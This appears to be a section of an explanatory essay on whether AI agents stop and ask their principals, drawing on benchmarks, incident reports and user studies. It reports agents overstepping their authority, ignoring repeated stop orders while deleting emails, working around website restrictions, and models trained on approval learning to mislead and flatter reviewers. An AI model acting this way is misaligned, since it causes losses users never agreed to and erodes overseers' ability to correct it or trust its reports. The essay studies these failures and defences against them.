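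Newer tests examine behaviour. Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 realistic scenarios with conflicting instructions and simulated tools. Corrigibility was one of six categories, and even the best models had weaknesses in some of them. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of an agent's work into shutdown tests. Carnegie Mellon University's ROGUE benchmark gave seven leading models 82 computer tasks in which a person tried to take back control. According to Live in the Future's *CMU Tested 7 Frontier AI Models for Obedience*, every model overrode human control, and the models best at completing tasks did so most often.

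Studies of training have had mixed results. Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. This reduced its rate of misconduct to zero in a test where it used tools on its own. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, or on stories about admirable AIs, also helped, and the improvement survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests.

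None of these experiments trained a model to have corrigibility as its only goal, so Harms's remark still seems to hold for CAST itself. Potham and Harms propose training models this way, with sizes from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. They would tell a trained model to be helpful, harmless and honest with the public, then give it a new order that conflicted with that instruction. A model with the intended goal would follow the new order, while one that had come to value helpfulness for its own sake might not.

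Harms also suggests a cheaper test that needs no AI. Researchers would explain corrigibility to ordinary people and ask them how a corrigible agent would behave in various situations. If the answers varied widely, corrigibility might not be a single, coherent idea that a model could learn.

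## Whether current AI agents stop and ask

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents. The case is close to the inbox example, except that Yue had explicitly asked for a check-in.

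### How the instruction disappeared

The same approach had worked well for Yue on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far larger. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explains that the size of her inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process, so it still had the task of tidying the inbox but apparently no longer had her order to wait.

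This is Yue's own diagnosis, and she wasn't sure it was complete. Before the incident, she had deleted all the instructions to be proactive that she could find, but thought she might have missed one.

The loss of the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored later ones. A screenshot on programmer Simon Willison's blog shows that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Perhaps it didn't read new messages until it had finished a batch of commands. Yue had to run to the computer the agent was using, and she lost the emails even though she had noticed the problem within minutes.

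She later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". Her question had just restated the instruction, so the agent could have given the same reply whether or not the instruction was available to it during the deletions. The reply therefore doesn't rule out her explanation, though it seems to contradict it.

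### Asking in words and enforcing in software

Yue's check-in was only an instruction in a conversation, so it could work only if the agent retained, understood and followed it. The software around an agent can enforce a check-in instead. For example, a mail program could let the agent read and label messages but hold every deletion until Yue clicked a button. Even if the agent lost her instruction, it could not delete anything without her click. The laboratory agent described earlier works this way.

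A simpler fix would be to store standing instructions outside the conversation and add them back after every compaction. If Yue's diagnosis is right, this would probably have helped her, but the agent would still have had to follow them.

Enforcement depends on a person giving a sensible answer, and on someone having anticipated the action. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent published sensitive code in a reply it posted from the user's account. A permission system could block all posting, but the same user might want the agent to post something the next day. What a user has authorised depends on the wording and circumstances of each request, so software can enforce only part of it, and the user has to rely on the agent's restraint for the rest.

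### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang and colleagues, mainly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, built AuthorizationBench to test whether agents stay within their instructions. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped, then expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel, finance and healthcare.

Each task comes with a list of actions that the user has not authorised. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any of them, whether or not it finishes the task or causes harm. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who asks for suggestions about what to delete from her inbox. If the agent deletes some messages itself, it has exceeded its authority, even if they were only worthless promotions.

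The test software does not block the unauthorised actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. A language model plays the user. It replies only when the agent contacts it, agrees to anything within the original request, and refuses anything on the list.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They ran every model in three *harnesses*, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and managing its memory. Another language model judged the resulting 6,864 runs. A human reviewer agreed with its judgement about authority in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

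The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. Across combinations of model, effort and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both with high effort in OpenAI's harness.

Zhang and colleagues built these tasks around situations known to lead agents astray, so the one-fifth average is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday tasks. The average may also miss some overstepping, because the judge looked only for actions on the list. The tasks were limited to 35 turns and about five minutes, so the results are little evidence of how an agent behaves when it works for days.

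Each task puts the agent under one of 14 kinds of pressure. In one kind, which closely matches Yue's account, a large amount of ordinary material makes the agent lose an early detail that set the limits of its task. Others include vague instructions and a permitted route that takes more steps than an unauthorised shortcut. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for malicious text planted by an outsider. Defending agents against attackers would therefore leave much of the overstepping unprevented.

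The stakes also made little difference to how often the agents overstepped. In 91 matched pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An agent that weighed the possible harm against the trouble of asking should overstep much less often when the action is harmful.

### What went with a lower rate

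Overall, agents exceeded their authority at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). With higher effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Agents that finished more of their tasks were no better at staying within their authority.

Asking the user was more promising. Agents contacted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and they overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. Adding up the published counts for each model gives the following figures:

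| Model | Runs in which it asked before finishing | Overstepped when it asked | Overstepped when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 12% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8% | 2% | 21% |
| GLM 5.3 | 30% | 18% | 26% |

The overall difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But they didn't make some agents ask and stop others from asking, so asking may not have caused the improvement. For example, agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see. Claude Sonnet 5 asked more often with high reasoning effort than with low (51% of runs against 40%), but it also overstepped more with high effort.

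In 313 runs, the agent both contacted the user and exceeded its authority. In 214 of these, it contacted the user only after its first overstep, too late for the user to prevent it.

Among only the runs in which the agent asked before overstepping, or asked and never overstepped, the rate of overstepping falls to about 5%. This comparison makes asking look more effective than it is, because an agent that oversteps in its first few moves has had little chance to ask beforehand. Still, it suggests that the 14.0% figure mixes check-ins made before overstepping with reports or apologies made afterward.

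In the other 99 runs, the agent asked the simulated user a question before overstepping. The user had instructions to refuse every action on the list, so the agent had either asked about something else or ignored the refusal.

### Whether agents can find the right question

An agent may not ask because it hasn't noticed that anything is missing. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for coding agents to fix. They removed important details from the problem descriptions, then compared an ordinary agent with a system in which one part looked for missing information and another wrote the code.

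The divided system, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for the ordinary agent. An agent that received the full descriptions solved 70.8%, according to a summary on the paper's Hugging Face page. Dividing the work therefore closed most of the gap caused by the missing details. The system also asked more questions about harder problems than about simple ones.

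The improvement is encouraging evidence about what current agents can do, because it came from giving part of the system the job of looking for gaps and didn't require a more capable model. Edwards and Schuster observe that developers mostly optimise agents to work alone, which may be why ordinary agents so often guess.

*CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that Edwards and Schuster's approach often misses necessary questions, as does simply telling a model to ask when it needs to. Its own method generates a wide range of possible questions, then discards those whose answers wouldn't change the program. This filter applies the value-of-information theorem described earlier. With a limit of five questions, the method struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding useless ones for all four coding agents tested.

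Both studies concern gaps in the description of a program. A coding agent can often find such a gap by trying to write the program, but an assistant could not learn from the office manager's inbox that she might need an old guarantee. Lin and colleagues found weak confidence estimates, so an agent that asks only when its estimated confidence is low will probably miss some of the questions it most needs to ask.

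### When an answer still helps

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing of an answer matters. They used 84 tasks with a missing piece of information and prevented the agents from asking for it. They supplied the information at a set point, from 10% to 90% of the way through the expected number of steps. Other agents had the information from the start or never received it.

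The table gives results for two kinds of missing information, the goal (what the agent should produce) and the input (the data it should use). Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the answer arrived | Goal, tool-use tasks | Input, tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
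| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal was almost as useful 10% of the way through as at the start, but it had lost most of its value by 30%. Answers about the input were less useful at the start and lost value more gradually. An assistant should therefore ask early whether "clear my inbox" means answering and filing the messages, but it can probably wait a little longer to ask which folder the manager wants it to use.

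Gulati and colleagues also conclude that an answer after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than no answer at all. Their code-repair results contradict this. An answer about the goal raised success from 46% to 71% even when it came 90% of the way through. In the tool-use tasks, late answers about the input did worse than no answer, but only by a few cases. Each column covers between 18 and 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little. The code-repair agents did better with an answer at 10% than with the same information from the start, presumably by chance.

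A third set of tasks, in a simulated office, provided little evidence about timing because the agents usually failed even with complete instructions. Gulati and colleagues used these tasks to test whether three models would ask questions without prompting. They gave each model a tool for questioning a simulated user and ran it 100 times with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

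Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because every task lacked information. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, but the two models differ in too many ways to conclude that asking less is better. The three models in this study are older than those Zhang and colleagues tested, although a Gemini model asked least in both studies.

When the models did ask, they usually asked late. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway. An inbox assistant that deleted messages at a steady pace and first asked at 43% would already have deleted about 1,700 of the 4,000.

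### Stopping at a restriction

The ask rates don't show whether an agent that didn't ask missed the problem or noticed it and carried on. Cases where something blocks the agent are better evidence of its willingness to ask, because it has a clear occasion to stop.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases of unintended actions by Claude, some involving websites run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often Claude stops as it should.

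A restriction on a website is often the only sign an agent gets that someone has not agreed to what it is doing. The restriction is not a refusal from the agent's principal, and the agent may treat it as a technical obstacle, like a broken link. An agent willing to check in would report the restriction and ask whether to continue. Doing this wouldn't require it to recognise a subtle gap in its instructions or remember something from thousands of messages earlier.

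*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access during its internal evaluations. Software enforces this restriction, which is much blunter than a check-in because it also blocks harmless visits. A narrower barrier has to account for an agent that looks for other routes. If a mail program requires approval for the delete command but lets the agent set a rule that erases old mail automatically, the manager may never be asked.

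## What a human's approval is worth

A check-in protects the principal only if the person answering notices when they should say no. In the inbox example, asking first was worth 5 points because the manager would never agree to lose the guarantee. People who supervise real agents are much less dependable than this manager, and an AI trained to win their approval can make them even less dependable.

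### What Claude Code users approve

The largest dataset comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until August 2026 asked by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes.

When the approval rate is high, the agent learns very little from each answer. Measured in bits, as the manager's choice among eight plans was, an answer to a permission prompt carries about 0.2 bits, while an answer about a plan carries nearly a full bit. The high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

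By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude run almost any command without asking.

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

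Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention of people who answer many permission prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic has a stake in these results, which it published to explain why it was making its own automated check the default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Developers would probably be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while harmful commands in real work often look routine.

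Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each. It found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### The inbox with a tired reviewer

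If the office manager approves every harmless deletion but stops harmful ones only as often as Anthropic's testers did, asking about the 4,000 messages is worth 5 × 0.136 = 0.68 points.

| Who answers | Harmful deletions stopped | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 100% | 5 |
| A tester early in a session | 17% | 0.85 |
| The average tester | 13.6% | 0.68 |
| A tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.25 |

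If asking a question loses 1 point, she would have to stop at least a fifth of the harmful deletions to make it worthwhile, and even the fresh testers stopped fewer than that. The late figure is also sensitive to mistaken refusals. If she refused just 3% of harmless deletions, she would lose 0.27 points, slightly more than her rare correct refusals would save.

An AI that reasons as in the off-switch game would therefore stop consulting her. But the deletion would be no safer, so designers have a reason to improve the question or make the deletion reversible before they let the assistant act without asking.

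### Why people stop looking

Independent findings are similar, though most come from small samples or self-reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

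Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so those who checked the code closely did not necessarily check the actions that produced it. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents.

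In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up reviewing requests because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust. This is a problem for an assistance game, because an assistant that learned from a tired manager's approvals would infer that she doesn't mind losing old mail.

Even people who aren't tired can miss errors, because the machine's work looks right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the basic tests supplied, which participants knew didn't cover everything. They fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79%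 of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Seeing the agent fail helped participants catch hidden defects, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 when the previous task had visibly gone wrong, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. These samples are tiny, but an agent that is usually right produces few visible failures to keep its supervisor alert.

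### When the AI learns to get a yes

An AI whose training rewards it for getting approval might become a skilled persuader, which would be a worse problem than an inattentive reviewer. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines asking a very capable AI for a plan to keep later AIs safe. If its goal is for people to be pleased with the answer, it will look for a plan that convinces them, which may not be one that works. Byrnes points out that people evidently do find incorrect plans convincing, since AI safety experts disagree about which plans are sound. Rewarding the AI for people's eventual satisfaction could be worse, because it could then earn more reward by changing the people themselves.

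Approval is then a proxy goal, like the unread count. Suppose the inbox assistant earns a reward whenever the manager says yes. "Shall I finish tidying up your old mail?" will earn more than "Shall I permanently delete 4,000 messages, some of them from suppliers?", and she can't take into account what the question leaves out. The assistant needn't intend to deceive her, because training strengthens whatever wording has got a yes before.

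Byrnes is concerned with future AIs that pursue one goal ruthlessly, unlike today's models, but the basic effect has already appeared in ordinary training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on rewards designed to imitate human judgement. One group of models answered questions about a long passage, and another wrote programs. Human reviewers then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

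Training the models raised reviewers' approval of their work by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the work more correct. Reviewers also became worse at spotting errors. In one version of the reading task, they accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests reviewers tended to try.

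*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent experiments in which people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an advisor. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a reliably accurate model far more than one that was always wrong (67% of the time against 21%). Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the accurate one did no better, at 38%.

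Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. Participants who noticed that a model was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. Conversations persuaded people much more than a single line stating the model's answer did. This is a reason to give permission prompts a short, fixed form.

Like the people without feedback, the office manager usually doesn't learn whether her decision was right. If she wrongly approves the deletion, she may not find out until the supplier's equipment breaks down. Current models also tend to flatter users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Users trusted the flattering models more, and training on their ratings could reinforce the flattery.

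Asking an AI to explain itself may not help the person approving its actions unless its goals include helping that person decide well. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an AI's answers were right. Those who saw the model's reasoning or an explanation accepted more of its answers, including wrong ones.

None of these experiments tested how agents word their own permission prompts, so it is unclear how much current agents already slant them. Developers can reduce the danger by never rewarding an agent for the approval itself. This is difficult because developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and a refused request often leaves a task unfinished.

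### Asking less often, and about plans

If people's attention wears out, the natural remedy is to ask them fewer questions, and only about larger matters. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this by having 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for.

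People who answered a prompt about every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went too far. In a second group, an AI model approved the routine actions and referred only ten to people, including all seven that went too far, of which they blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask first, and when it did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

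Cutting the questions from 18 to 10 didn't make people more careful. But 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so we can't infer much from the experiment about someone answering their fiftieth. Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Roughly one in three people in the first two groups let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to excuse.

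Asking people to confirm plans looks more promising, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. Rejecting a plan does not necessarily prevent harm, because the user may only want the work done another way. But how the work is done is often what people most want to correct. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers were about twice as likely to interrupt an agent for misunderstanding the task (65%) as for being about to run a risky command (34%). People can also judge a plan without reading code.

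The agent may still depart from an approved plan, so the few commands that could do lasting damage need a separate approval prompt that people can understand.

### Showing what an action will change

Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send a file called report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices that the user wanted to keep private. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers each judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones.

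The last column of the table applies their results to the inbox example, counting both the losses that refusals prevent and the good deletions they block.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Value of the question in the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.50 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.93 |
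| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 2.25 |
| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 2.52 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The sentence about the combined effect probably helped too, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the short description, these reviewers did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because half the requests they saw were harmful. Someone who sees one harmful request among hundreds has much less reason to read the extra lines, which also take twice as long.

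The design also helps if the agent might slant its questions. Separate software records what the agent did and writes the description from that record, so the agent never describes its own request. In a test without human reviewers, this software detected 89% of 120 violations. When it misses a violation, the reviewer sees a reassuring summary.

A prompt could also state whether the user can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. For the manager, the most useful line would probably be "You cannot recover these messages", shown next to a few of the messages from suppliers.

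The AI researcher John Schulman (2023), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, proposed a more demanding standard. Before any consequential action, the AI would have to make sure that the human understood the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks. It might have to teach her the background first and then quiz her. A quiz would stop people from clicking without reading. But an AI seeking her approval would be choosing both the lesson and the questions, so someone else should write the quiz. Schulman expects strong pressure to drop such a rule because it would slow everything down.

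### Letting software do the screening

Since August 2026, new sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code on most individual and team plans have by default used an automated check instead of permission prompts. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For riskier actions, such as running shell commands or contacting websites, a second AI model decides whether the user has authorised them. If that model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

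The second model receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations. Anthropic removed them so that Claude could not talk the model into a bad decision. The check performed worse in tests where the model also saw Claude's messages and the results of its commands. Human reviewers might also make better decisions without seeing the explanations.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to clean up a code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic says the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review"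 where the stakes are high.

A person who reviewed whatever the check lets through would add little if they behaved like the testers. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. It seems more sensible to require a person's approval for certain kinds of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes engineers who do this. One approves each step by hand when working on live systems, and two others insist on approving anything that Claude sends to other people. They let the check decide for the rest of their work. Across all users, Claude now runs nine times longer between interruptions.

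### Whether this is still checking with humans

A Claude Code user who turns on automated screening has, in a sense, authorised a second AI to answer check-ins for her. She relies on that AI's guess about what she would allow, whereas the laboratory operator described earlier, who also consented in advance, agreed to specific limits.

The guess also leaves out the main benefit of asking, which is that she knows her own wishes better than the AI does. A screening model can predict what most people would object to, which is enough to prevent many disasters, but it gets no new information from her. Actions that only the model approves are therefore better described as automatically supervised. Only the cases that reach her are check-ins, and Claude Code falls back on her approval after repeated blocks, which may not be when her answer matters most.

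Suppose the manager had told her assistant only to clear her inbox. A screening model like Anthropic's would probably block the permanent deletion, because her instruction doesn't clearly authorise it. The assistant could archive the messages instead, which would keep the guarantee without anyone having to ask her. But if she had written "delete everything more than a year old", the model would treat that as clear consent and allow the deletion. The assistant would then have to show her the guarantee and ask whether she meant to delete it too.
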